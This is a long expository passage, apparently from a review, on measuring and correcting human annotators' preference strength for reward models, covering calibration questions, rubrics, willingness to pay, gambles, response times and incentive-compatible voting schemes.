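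In *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce such problems, and the time vignettes take, by showing people's health in pictures instead of text. Another approach is to use pictures unrelated to the survey's topic.

### Grey circles and other calibration questions

In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) corrected people's ratings of their own lives using calibration questions, such as how dark a grey circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. That question has no agreed numerical answer, but the circle is equally dark for everyone. They surveyed US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Of the 5,970 people who completed the survey, the main analysis used 3,358 who passed strict quality checks.

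Participants used a slider from "lowest level possible" to "highest level possible" to rate 33 aspects of their wellbeing and answer 18 calibration questions. Nine of the calibration questions were visual and covered the darkness of circles, the curviness of lines and the size of regions on a fictional continent. The other nine were vignettes about memory, access to information and local crime. Each topic had a low, a medium and a high item, and the researchers avoided extreme items so that few answers would fall at the ends of the scale.

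When they plotted one group's average calibration ratings against another's, the points fell close to a straight line. They therefore describe each person's scale use with two numbers, a shifter and a stretcher, which correspond to offset and slope. Leaving out random errors,

rating = 60 + shifter + stretcher × (w − 60),

where w is the average rating the whole sample would give the same thing. The centre of about 60 comes from the data and makes the shifter and stretcher uncorrelated.

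People differed widely on both. The shifter had a standard deviation of about 8 points, and 95% of stretchers lay between 0.4 and 1.6. Suppose two people have a shifter of zero and rate two things that the sample would rate at 60 and 80. The person with a stretcher of 0.4 rates them at 60 and 68, and the person with a stretcher of 1.6 rates them at 60 and 92. The second gap is four times the first, although the two people made identical judgments.

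Using one kind of rating to correct another works only if people use the scale in the same way across topics. In a follow-up survey, 701 people answered 388 calibration questions on 60 topics. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in scale use was common to all topics. The share rose to three-quarters when they left out the visual questions and vignettes about matters such as government corruption. People may use the scale more consistently within related topics, or they may read their own circumstances into every vignette, which would make their answers look consistent even if their scale use was not.

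The visual questions avoid this problem but are less related to the subject of the survey. People's average ratings on them had a correlation of only 0.12 with their average wellbeing ratings, compared with 0.39 for the vignettes. For the spread of ratings, the correlations were 0.12 and 0.46. Real differences in wellbeing weaken all these correlations, so even 0.12 is some evidence that people have similar rating habits when they judge grey circles and when they answer questions about their lives.

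These habits also lasted over time. When 2,472 participants answered the 18 questions again, typically after seven weeks, about 89% of the variation in stretchers persisted, but only 55% of the variation in shifters did. This is encouraging for preference data, where the stretcher matters more.

To validate the correction, the researchers asked participants to rate their height on the slider and to report it in feet and inches. If the ratings tracked height perfectly, a rise of one standard deviation in height would go with a rise of one standard deviation in the rating. It went with a rise of 0.49 standard deviations before the correction and 0.85 after. For weight, the Figure increased from 0.40 to 0.91. The correction also brought ratings of air quality, crime and family financial support closer to objective measures.

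These gains probably overstate how much the method corrected for differences in how annotators use the scale. The method divides the corrected ratings by a standard deviation that excludes estimated random error. This smaller divisor raises the result even when everyone uses the scale the same way.

### What the correction changed

Adjusting for scale use barely changed how life satisfaction was related to income, marriage, religion and other characteristics, but it changed several of the same relationships for anxiety. Benjamin and colleagues attribute this difference to where answers fall on the scale. Demographic groups gave similar ratings to calibration items near 70, where average life satisfaction lies, but different ratings to items near 55, close to the average for the anxiety question.

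Estimates of inequality changed much more. The variance of wellbeing across people fell by more than half, although about four-fifths of the reduction came from removing random error and only one-fifth from removing differences in scale use. The researchers also ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many answers. They think the second dimension in the uncorrected data was an artefact of differences in how much each person stretches the scale.

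All these results concern groups. Benjamin and colleagues advise against correcting each person's wellbeing ratings individually because the estimates are too noisy. Even with 18 calibration questions, the standard error of a person's estimated stretcher averaged 0.27, compared with a standard deviation of 0.38 in the estimates across people. Correcting a rating means dividing by the stretcher, which can magnify errors. If someone's true stretcher is 0.5, a 10-point gap should become 20 points, but an estimate one standard error too low, at 0.23, would make it 43.

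This is a serious obstacle for reward models, which often learn from one annotator's judgment of a pair. Halving the standard error would take roughly four times as many questions, or about 72. Shrinking each estimate towards the average, as Raj does in PEBS, would prevent the worst errors but leave some real differences in scale use uncorrected. Correcting by demographic group wouldn't help much either, because demographics explained only 7% of the variation in shifters and 14% in stretchers.

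Kaiser (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity"*, calls the method a major innovation but asks for more diverse and reliable samples. Prati (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity"*, calls the paper extraordinary. According to The Unjournal's *Evaluation package*, which publishes the reviews, Prati also doubts that anyone knows how well the correction works with two or three calibration questions, the most that most surveys could include. Prati suspects that the burden of adding these questions is one reason few large surveys have adopted vignettes in twenty years. At the time of the reviews, Benjamin and colleagues were preparing a revised version with data from a large representative sample.

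Calibration questions may be less of a burden in annotation than in surveys, because a professional annotator who labels responses for weeks could answer dozens of them in a small fraction of that time.

### Shared standards for annotators and model judges

AI developers already use shared material, mainly to make annotators answer alike from the start. Guidelines can give a worked example for each label, as Wang and colleagues did when they explained which faults in one response make the other "much better" or only "slightly better". Annotators can practice on such examples during training and get feedback when their labels differ from the intended ones. A developer can also show all annotators the same very good and very bad responses to mark the ends of a rating scale, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggested for translation.

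Evidence from surveys suggests that such measures help but don't make answers fully comparable. King and colleagues note that concrete labels for the ends of a scale are often insufficient, and that many surveys remain only partly comparable after half a century of work on clearer questions. Annotators who agree about the ends may also disagree about the middle. For example, Ann and Ben may both give the worst response 0 and the best 100, but start calling responses "adequate" at different scores.

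Some surveys have let respondents choose their own examples of the extremes, such as their most liberal and most conservative friends. King and colleagues point out that this doesn't make answers comparable if people know different examples. Annotators would have the same problem, since someone who has read only mediocre machine-written poems may have a modest idea of the best possible one.

Written explanations can be used to correct labels after they are collected. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers judge how completely language models answered questions about articles. Five workers rated each answer "complete", "missing minor", "missing major" or "missing all", and explained why. In one case, workers noticed the same missing sentences but disagreed about whether the omission was minor or major.

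GPT-4 then converted each label and explanation into a score from 0 to 100, using a rubric that set how many points to deduct for each kind of omission. The rubric called for deducting 5 to 30 points for a minor omission and at least 40 for the loss of a major part of the answer. The researchers kept "complete" at 100 and "missing all" at 0. "Missing minor" averaged 79 and "missing major" averaged 51, so the step from "missing major" to "missing all" was more than twice as large as the step from "complete" to "missing minor".

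Three experts applied the same rubric to 145 of the judgments, and the rescaled scores were closer to the experts' scores than were scores that ignored the explanations. Agreement between workers stayed about the same. Wadhwa and colleagues had selected eight crowdworkers for attentive, well-reasoned answers, and these workers still differed in opinion, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the low agreement.

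In this method, a language model rescales human annotators' scores. It can distinguish an annotator who sees a different fault from one who uses a harsher word for the same fault, as long as the explanation mentions the fault. It isn't designed to measure how strongly each annotator cares about a fault. If two people both write that an answer omits the maximum dose of a drug, the rubric should give them similar scores, even though one of them may care more about the omission because they take the drug.

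Rubrics can also calibrate model judges, which are language models that rate responses or documents in place of people. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that compare documents found by a search engine. A judge's comparisons give each document a Bradley-Terry score θ, but the scores for different search queries have no common zero or unit. The judge therefore also answers five yes-or-no questions about every document, from whether it is on topic to whether it covers the topic in depth.

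Item response theory, a family of methods for scoring test-takers on common questions, then links the queries. The documents play the part of test-takers, and

P(document passes a question) = σ(γ(τθ + α − β)).

For every query, β is the question's difficulty and γ is how sharply the question separates better documents from worse ones. Each query has its own offset α and scale factor τ, which in this formula multiplies the score and isn't a measure of noise. The scale factor was 0.86 at the 5th percentile of queries and 2.72 at the 95th, so the same gap in raw scores could mean about three times as large a gap in relevance for one query as for another. Calibration never changes the order of documents within a query, but it raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.54 to 0.80.

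This calibration corrects a model judge's grades for differences between queries, not differences between human annotators. The 46 people in the study supplied grades for testing the judge, and Schmidt and colleagues didn't estimate an offset and slope for each person. A developer could adapt the formula by using a separate α and τ for each annotator instead of each query. The yes-or-no questions would then act as reference items if annotators applied them the same way. But when a document contains a direct answer, someone who badly needs it and someone who is mildly curious should both say yes, so their responses wouldn't show how much each has at stake.

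### Equal darkness, unequal stakes

In the earlier example of personal thresholds, Ann says "much better" half the time when the reward difference is 1, and Ben does when it is 3. Reference items seem able to show whether Ben reserves strong words for larger differences or cares a third as much as Ann, which strength labels alone can't show.

Suppose Ann and Ben also compare grey circles, and Ann says "much darker" half the time when two circles differ by 10 shades. If Ben needs a difference of 30 shades to say it as often, he seems to reserve strong words for larger differences in general, which would explain his labels for responses. If he also needs only 10 shades, he seems to use strong words as Ann does, so the explanation for his labels would have to be that he cares less about the responses.

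The second inference is much weaker than it looks, because Ben might use "much" like Ann for circles and more sparingly for responses.

| Why Ben rarely says "much better" | Circles: Ben's threshold (Ann's is 10) | Responses: Ben's threshold (Ann's is 1) |
|---|---|---|
| He reserves strong words for large differences of any kind | 30 | 3 |
| He cares a third as much about responses | 10 | 3 |
| He reserves strong words only when judging responses | 10 | 3 |

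The last two rows are identical, so rating more circles can't distinguish them. The last row's case is plausible, since Benjamin and colleagues attribute about two-fifths of the variation in scale use to particular topics. Circles can also mislead if people see them differently. If Ben's screen exaggerates contrast, his circle ratings will spread out, and the correction will wrongly shrink his preferences. Benjamin and colleagues have to assume such differences in perception are unsystematic.

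A developer might try to avoid the problem of transfer by using responses as the reference items, but this assumes that each pair of responses matters equally to both annotators. Suppose Ann and Ben compare the same twenty pairs, and the developer adjusts Ben's labels to match Ann's. If Ben really cares a third as much, he will use weaker labels on these pairs too, and the developer will mistake his weaker preferences for a habit of understatement. The labels for these pairs would be the same in all three rows of the table.

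Reference items about a narrower question, such as accuracy, are a useful compromise. The developer can plant a known number of errors in each of two answers and ask Ann and Ben how much more accurate one is than the other. They may agree that three wrong doses make a medical answer much less accurate, even if Ann needs the medicine and Ben doesn't. Their labels would then be comparable as judgments of accuracy, but they wouldn't show how much more Ann stands to lose than Ben from the errors.

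Benjamin and colleagues similarly argue that researchers need a common scale to compare the wellbeing of groups, but that a common scale isn't enough. The survey question must also capture what the researcher means by utility, and the corrected ratings must have the right form for averaging across people.

### Building shared items into preference collection

A developer who wants to correct strength labels needs reference pairs, since annotators give these labels to pairs of responses. One possible procedure is as follows:

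1. Write about 20 pairs with countable differences. For example, one response might contain 1, 2, 4 or 8 more arithmetic errors than an otherwise identical one. Ask how much more accurate the better response is, using the same words as the usual strength labels.
2. Give these pairs to every annotator, mixed with ordinary comparisons and spread over several sessions. Repeat some of them to measure noise and to see whether an annotator's thresholds drift.
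3. Estimate each annotator's thresholds, and pull uncertain estimates towards the average.
4. Train the reward model with these thresholds held fixed, so that it can't explain a difference in wording by changing the rewards.

Suppose Ann starts to say "much better" at a difference of two errors and Ben at four. The developer would set Ben's threshold for "much better" at twice Ann's, so that the same label from Ben counts as evidence of a larger difference. This assumes that the finding about accuracy also holds for preferences in general, and the developer should test that assumption before relying on it.

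One way to test whether annotators' labeling habits carry over between subjects is to add a second set of reference pairs on a different subject, such as summaries with planted omissions. Benjamin and colleagues' analysis of 60 topics offers a model for this test. If the annotators who use "much" sparingly for arithmetic also do so for summaries, their habits probably extend to other judgments of quality. If not, the developer would need separate thresholds for each kind of task, or should leave the labels uncorrected.

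At a minute per pair, 20 reference pairs would take more than a quarter of the 70 minutes that PRISM's participants spent on average, but only a small part of a professional annotator's first day. Preference-strength labels may need more reference items than a slider does, because a choice between a few words contains less information than a number from 0 to 100.

None of the preference datasets discussed so far used this procedure. PRISM's participants rated the same responses only by chance. In HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, several annotators rated each pair on purpose, but nobody fixed the true differences between those responses in advance, so the shared pairs can't serve as reference items.

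## Are money, gambles, response times or point budgets better measures of strength?

Reference items can show that Ben uses "much better" more sparingly than Ann, but not how much the choice matters to either of them. A developer could instead measure strength outside the rating scale by asking annotators what they would pay for the better response, having them choose between gambles, or timing their decisions.

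### Trade-offs between prompts

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum argue for money with an example in which two models answer the same three prompts. Model A fixes a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, and model B makes small improvements on the other two. B wins two of the three comparisons. But if the medical fix is worth 100 and each of B's improvements is worth 0.2, A is better by 99.6 in total.

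No training method that uses only which response won can always pick the best available model. The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, each model being better on one. Two developers might agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their choices would be identical, so any such method would give them both the same model, which would be the wrong one for one of them.

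Ordinary training often improves the loss on some comparisons while worsening it on others. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons while training a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with.

Their remedy is willingness to pay, the most a person would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. At any higher price, the person would rather keep the money. The training loss is then

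(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²,

where w is the payment, so a payment of $5 teaches the reward model a gap of 5. Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, valued over 25,000 pairs of responses. They reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than plain choices. Not all the values are in dollars. For some pairs, the annotators used multiples of a reference improvement with a value of 1, and the published dataset contains both kinds.

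### What training on payments achieved

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for an annotator to judge each model as a whole. Annotators chose a response and stated a payment for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on payments selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the payment method's choice was at least as good as the alternative in 44 and ordinary DPO's in 16, with ties counting for both.

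This is good evidence that payments help settle trade-offs between prompts. However, Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, so the true advantage may be smaller than the one they measured.

In a second test, a reward model stood in for the annotators and supplied exact differences in reward. Training on these differences achieved 50% more reward, on average, than training on only their signs. This shows how useful perfect strength information would be, but the test did not examine whether people can supply it.

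The third test fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on the payments the five annotators stated. The first five rows below show how often the trained model favoured the response the annotator preferred.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| All held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
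| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

This pattern is what we'd expect if payments direct training towards important differences and away from style. But both models did little better than a coin flip across all pairs, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these figures. The results also depend heavily on β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The table uses 0.1. With a β of 0.01, payments raised accuracy across all pairs from 50% to 65%, and with 0.25 both methods scored 34%.

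### One developer or many annotators

Whitfill and Slocum's theory concerns only the developer's preference, and they say they aren't combining the preferences of different people. They divide each annotator's payments by that annotator's standard deviation, and justify this by noting that multiplying all of one developer's rewards by the same positive number never changes which model is best.

The fact doesn't justify that step, because the division uses a different number for each person, the standard deviation of their own payments. Suppose Ann would pay $20 to get X instead of Y, and Ben would pay $3 to get Y instead of X. If the standard deviation is $20 for Ann's payments and $2 for Ben's, the division turns Ann's $20 into 1 and Ben's $3 into 1.5, so Ben's preference gets the higher score although Ann would pay more.

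| Adjustment | Ann, for X | Ben, for Y | Total favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 3 | X by 17 |
| Divide everything by 10 | 2 | 0.3 | X by 1.7 |
| Divide by each person's standard deviation | 1 | 1.5 | Y by 0.5 |

The division matters even if only the developer's preference counts. Each pair in the training data was valued by only one annotator, so changing Ann's divisor changes how much her prompts matter relative to Ben's.

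Dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation is defensible if the annotators are estimating what the developer would pay. Differences in spread are then mostly errors, and the division removes them, provided that everyone puts a value on a similar mix of prompts. But if Ann and Ben are stating what they themselves would pay, the division assumes that their preferences are equally strong overall. It also removes the main advantage of using money, that a dollar is the same amount whoever offers it.

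Whitfill and Slocum report that after this adjustment, the combined payments form a smooth distribution with a single peak. They take this as a sign that differences between annotators caused no problems in aggregate. This is weak evidence, because once everyone's spread was equal, the payments could form the same shape even if they meant very different things to different annotators.

### Rich annotators and imaginary payments

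A dollar is the same amount for everyone, but it isn't worth the same to everyone. If the worth of a dollar stays constant for each person over small sums, then

payment = utility difference / worth of a dollar to that person.

Suppose Ann and Ben each gain 10 units of utility from getting the response they prefer. A dollar is worth 5 units to Ann, who is poor, and 1 unit to Ben, who is rich. Ann would pay up to $2 and Ben up to $10, so if strength were measured in dollars, Ben would outweigh four people like Ann who each care as much as he does.

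This doesn't affect the single developer in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, but a developer who represents many people has to address it. One option is to weight payments by income. If the worth of a dollar is inversely proportional to income, and Ben earns five times as much as Ann, each dollar he pays should count a fifth as much as one of hers. The developer then has to defend that assumption, and two people with the same income may have very different expenses.

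Dividing payments by their standard deviation would also remove the effect of wealth, but it would erase real differences in intensity, as it does with ratings.

The other common objection is that nobody in the experiment paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum reply that real and hypothetical payments usually don't differ greatly, citing a 2005 review of many experiments. If everyone overstated their payments by 30%, the order of the totals wouldn't change, but if Ann overstates hers by 10% and Ben by 100%, the effect is like a difference in slope on a rating scale. The annotators were also valuing answers to other people's questions, so they had to imagine the benefit as well as the payment.

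Economists can attach real money to such questions. In a standard design, a person states the most they would pay for an item, and a computer then draws a random price. If the price is no higher than that maximum, the person pays it and gets the item. Suppose a response is worth $3 to Ann. If she says $5 and the price is $4, she loses a dollar. If she says $2 and the price is $2.50, she misses a gain of 50 cents. She does best by saying $3, because her answer determines whether she buys but not what she pays. This argument fails if her answer also trains a model that she wants to influence.

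### Choices between gambles

Gambles measure strength without money. The developer offers Ann her middle response for certain, or a gamble that gives her the best response with probability p and the worst otherwise. The developer then varies p until she finds the two equally good. At that point,

u(middle) = p × u(best) + (1 − p) × u(worst).

If Ann is indifferent between the middle response and a gamble with a 60% chance of her best response and a 40% chance of her worst, the middle response lies 60% of the way from her worst to her best. The same method works across prompts. In the medical example, where the medical fix is worth 100 and a small improvement 0.2, a 1-in-500 chance of the fix is as good as a small improvement for sure.

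Whitfill and Slocum's theory relies on preferences between gambles. They assume that the developer can compare any two models, including models that give responses at random, and that these comparisons satisfy four standard conditions. The most demanding is independence, which requires a developer who prefers model A to model B to also prefer a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C. Under these conditions, the developer's preferences correspond to a sum of rewards over prompts, and the rewards are unique apart from their unit and a constant for each prompt. They suggest that future work measure preference strength through such gambles.

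People's choices between gambles often violate independence, and many people treat very small probabilities as larger than they are. An annotator who overweights them this way would accept too small a chance of the medical fix, so the developer would overestimate the fix's value. Pairs with similar stakes avoid this problem because they don't require very small probabilities.

Even perfect answers wouldn't put different people's utilities on a common scale, because multiplying all of Ben's utilities by ten leaves him indifferent at the same p. The developer would still need an assumption, such as the equal-range rule, to compare them.

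### Response times

People usually decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option, and slowly when the options seem nearly equal. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model. While someone compares A and B, evidence in favour of A builds up at a rate d, the utility difference, while random disturbances push it up and down. The person picks A when the evidence reaches a and B when it reaches −a. A larger a means more caution, because the person waits for more evidence. If the random disturbances have a size of 1,

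P(A over B) = σ(2ad), and mean decision time = (a / d) × tanh(ad).

Here tanh(ad) is the share of choices for A minus the share for B, so dividing it by the mean decision time gives d / a. The table, which uses a = 1 and the model's time units, shows why decision times are useful.

| Utility difference d | Picks A | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
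| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Between the last two rows, the choices hardly change but the decision time halves. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) fitted the model to each participant in three real datasets of choices and response times. It then simulated how reliably software could find each person's favourite option. Using response times as well as choices reduced errors in all three datasets. In further simulations, response times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when they were weak.

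Response times are harder to use for training reward models because annotators usually compare each pair only once, so the average decision time for a pair is unknown. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) designed a loss in which small errors in the estimated average time have almost no effect on the learned reward. In tests on AI-generated images, it produced smaller reward errors than training on choices alone. But they simulated the choices and times with the same equations that the method assumes, and gave every simulated annotator the same reward function.

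In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026), a model infers a new person's rewards from a few examples of that person's choices. The paper proves that the model's predictions can remain wrong no matter how many choices it is given, and that adding response times removes this bias. The proof covers a simplified one-layer network, so it doesn't show that the choices themselves lack the information needed to infer the rewards. The paper also assumes that everyone is equally cautious, but real annotators may differ.

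| | Utility difference d | Caution a | Noise | Picks A | Mean decision time | Choice difference ÷ time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 1 | 1 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 2 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 1 | 98.2% | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Cara | 4 | 2 | 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 2 |

Ann cares twice as much as Ben, but the last column makes it look like four times as much because Ben is also more cautious. A developer could correct for this. The choices reveal a × d, which is 2 for both people, and multiplying that by d / a gives d². Taking the square root gives the utility difference, which is 2 for Ann and 1 for Ben.

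The correction works only if everyone has the same noise. Cara cares twice as much as Ann, but her caution and noise are also doubled, so she makes the same choices in the same time. Multiplying a person's utilities, caution and noise by the same positive number changes neither choices nor response times. Response times therefore, like strength labels, do not determine a common unit across people.

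Text makes response times even harder to interpret. An annotator may spend a minute reading two long answers and two seconds deciding between them, so a small error in the estimated reading time could hide the decision time entirely. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat the time needed to take in a picture as constant, but that for language it may depend on the text. Li and colleagues warn that crowdworkers' attention can wander, which also lengthens their times. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest ranking times only within each annotator's comparisons, which protects against differences in personal speed but doesn't allow strength to be compared between people.

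### Which of two preferences is stronger?

A developer can also ask annotators about preference strength without using any scale. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) propose showing an annotator two comparisons, such as A over B and C over D, and asking which preference is stronger. This resembles MACBETH, a decision-analysis method from 1994 that builds a numerical scale from people's judgments about which differences matter more.

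The answer goes into a margin loss, but the margin comes from the model's own rewards instead of a table:

loss = −log σ(stronger gap − weaker gap).

Suppose the model gives the stronger preference a reward gap of 1 and the weaker one a gap of 1.5. The loss is 0.97, and it falls to 0.31 if training raises the stronger preference's gap to 2.5. Training treats the weaker gap as a fixed number at each step because it could otherwise reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Chittepu and colleagues also limit the margin to between 0 and 10 to keep training stable.

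They trained a three-billion-parameter model with a DPO version of this loss. The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models scored the responses. A preference counted as stronger when the gap between its two responses' scores was larger. Margins and weights in the table use these score gaps directly, and an automated judge decided the wins.

| Training method | Test pairs ranked correctly | RewardBench | Wins against ordinary DPO |
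|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | 75.5 | – |
| Score gap as a margin | 71.9% | 77.5 | 61.3% |
| Score gap as a weight | 72.1% | 77.1 | 53.7% |
| Stronger-or-weaker answers, each preference used equally | 80.0% | 76.7 | 57.8% |
| Stronger-or-weaker answers, random pairs of preferences | 71.1% | 78.9 | 62.4% |

One version of the new method uses each preference equally, which trains the model more on close pairs and raises accuracy on similar test data. The other version uses random pairing, which trains more often on strong preferences, and it produced the better language model.

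In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences. The random version won 62.2% of comparisons against ordinary DPO and the score-margin version won 56.9%, but all the methods had similar RewardBench scores. No human annotator compared preferences in either test, so we don't know how well people would do it. They would have to read two prompts and four responses for each comparison, though they wouldn't need to compare every possible pair. The 5,000 preferences in this test form about 12.5 million pairs, and the researchers sampled only 10,000.

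Chittepu and colleagues expect these answers to be more consistent across annotators than numerical scores. That is plausible where the inconsistency comes from annotators using a scale differently, since nobody has to decide where "much better" begins. But Ann can compare only her own preferences, so her answers don't show whether she cares more than Ben. The same is true of the rankings that Kaufmann and colleagues use.

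### Exaggeration

So far we have assumed that people report their preferences honestly. If stronger labels carry more weight, an annotator who wants influence should always choose the strongest one. In a scaled loss that gives "slightly better" a weight of 1 and "much better" a weight of 3, an annotator can triple the effect of an answer, without penalty, by choosing the stronger label. If everyone does this, every label has the same strength and the method records only which option each annotator prefers. If only some people do it, they gain influence and those who answer honestly lose it.

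Paid annotators may not care what the final model does, so the incentive to exaggerate is probably stronger when a product's own users supply the feedback. Hypothetical payments are just as easy to inflate. Response times could have the same problem, because annotators who learned that fast answers count more could click sooner.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study incentives to misreport preferences mathematically in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one of their examples, with feature names added here, Ann values only detail and Ben values only warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both features, while B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. A wins because its total value to the two of them is 1, compared with 0.75 for B. If Ann pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, A appears worthless to her and its total falls to 0.5. B then wins,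 which gives Ann 0.25 more than A would and Ben 0.5 less.

Limiting how strong a preference anyone can state doesn't solve this. Suppose the limit is 10, ten people each value response A at slightly less than 1, and an eleventh values A at 0 and B at 0.01. The ten state their true values, which total just under 10. The eleventh claims to care intensely about a feature of B that matters to nobody, and states a value for B just below the limit. B wins narrowly, and the group gets a total value of 0.01 instead of about 10. The limit fails because the honest people use only a tenth of what it allows.

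Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that any method that never rewards dishonesty achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible total for k people. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must always follow one fixed person, always choose between the same two options, or pick at random among rules of these kinds. Following one person can be very bad for the other k − 1.

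As a compromise, they estimate how much each person values each feature and take the median instead of the average. If five people's weights for brevity are −2, 1, 1, 2 and 3, the median is 1, and it stays at 1 if the last person claims 300 instead of 3. With enough data, and if the model can adjust each feature separately, people gain little by misreporting. But taking the median also discards honest information about intensity, as it does when a planner judges policies by the median gain. These results describe incentives and worst cases, not how often real annotators exaggerate.

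Another approach is to charge people for their influence. Suppose Ann would pay $4 for X, Cara $3 for X and Ben $6 for Y. X wins by $7 to $6. Without Ann, Y would have won, and the other two would have been better off by $3 in total. Ann therefore pays $3, which leaves her with a net gain of $1. Stating a higher value wouldn't change her payment or the result, so she has no reason to exaggerate. The method works only with real payments, and Kleine Buening and colleagues think these are often impractical. It also counts a rich person's dollar the same as a poor person's.

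### Fixed budgets and quadratic costs

Point budgets discourage exaggeration without using money. If each annotator has 100 points to divide among a batch of comparisons, they can't double every answer, because points used on one comparison aren't available for another. Whitfill and Slocum suggest a fixed budget for willingness to pay as future work.

Simple point budgets still reward exaggeration. Suppose Ann has 100 points to divide between two comparisons. Her preferences have strengths of 3 and 4, and each point has the same influence wherever she puts it. A point on the second comparison is always worth more to her, so she should put all 100 there. The developer would learn which preference is stronger but would wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about the other comparison.

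Quadratic costs fix this by making each extra vote on the same comparison more expensive than the last. One vote costs 1 point, two votes cost 4 and ten cost 100. Ann's best plan is to buy 6 votes on the first comparison and 8 on the second, which costs 36 + 64 = 100 points. Her benefit is proportional to 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, whereas ten votes on the second comparison alone would give 40. Her votes are in the same 3:4 ratio as her true strengths, so the developer can read the ratio from them.

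This works only if Ann expects each vote to have the same influence on both comparisons. If she thinks everyone else will agree with her on the second, she should save her votes for the first. A quadratic budget doesn't prevent every lie either. In the example with detail and warmth, suppose the squares of Ann's two stated weights can't sum to more than 1. She can still claim weights of 0.71 for detail and −0.71 for warmth, and B then wins by 0.53 to 0.50.

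Budgets also remove differences in how much people care overall. Suppose Ben's strengths on the same two comparisons are 30 and 40. He cares ten times as much as Ann about both, but his best plan is also to cast 6 and 8 votes. A quadratic budget gives everyone's votes the same sum of squares, while a simple budget gives everyone the same total number of points. If each person's votes average zero over the same number of comparisons, equal sums of squares mean equal standard deviations. Whitfill and Slocum impose the same equality by dividing payments by each annotator's standard deviation.

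The argument for equal point budgets is that everyone should have the same total influence, regardless of their wealth or how strongly they word their preferences. This is easiest to accept when everyone votes on the same varied set of comparisons. If Ann's batch is all drug doses and Ben's is all limericks, equal budgets make the limericks count as much as the doses. Letting people save points for later batches would help, because Ben could spend few on limericks and more on comparisons he cares about.

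A developer could instead let people buy votes with real money at quadratic prices. Someone who cared more about everything could then buy more votes, but so could someone who was richer. With free points, the developer has to make sure that nobody has two accounts, because even splitting the same 100 points between two accounts gives about 14 votes on a single comparison instead of 10.
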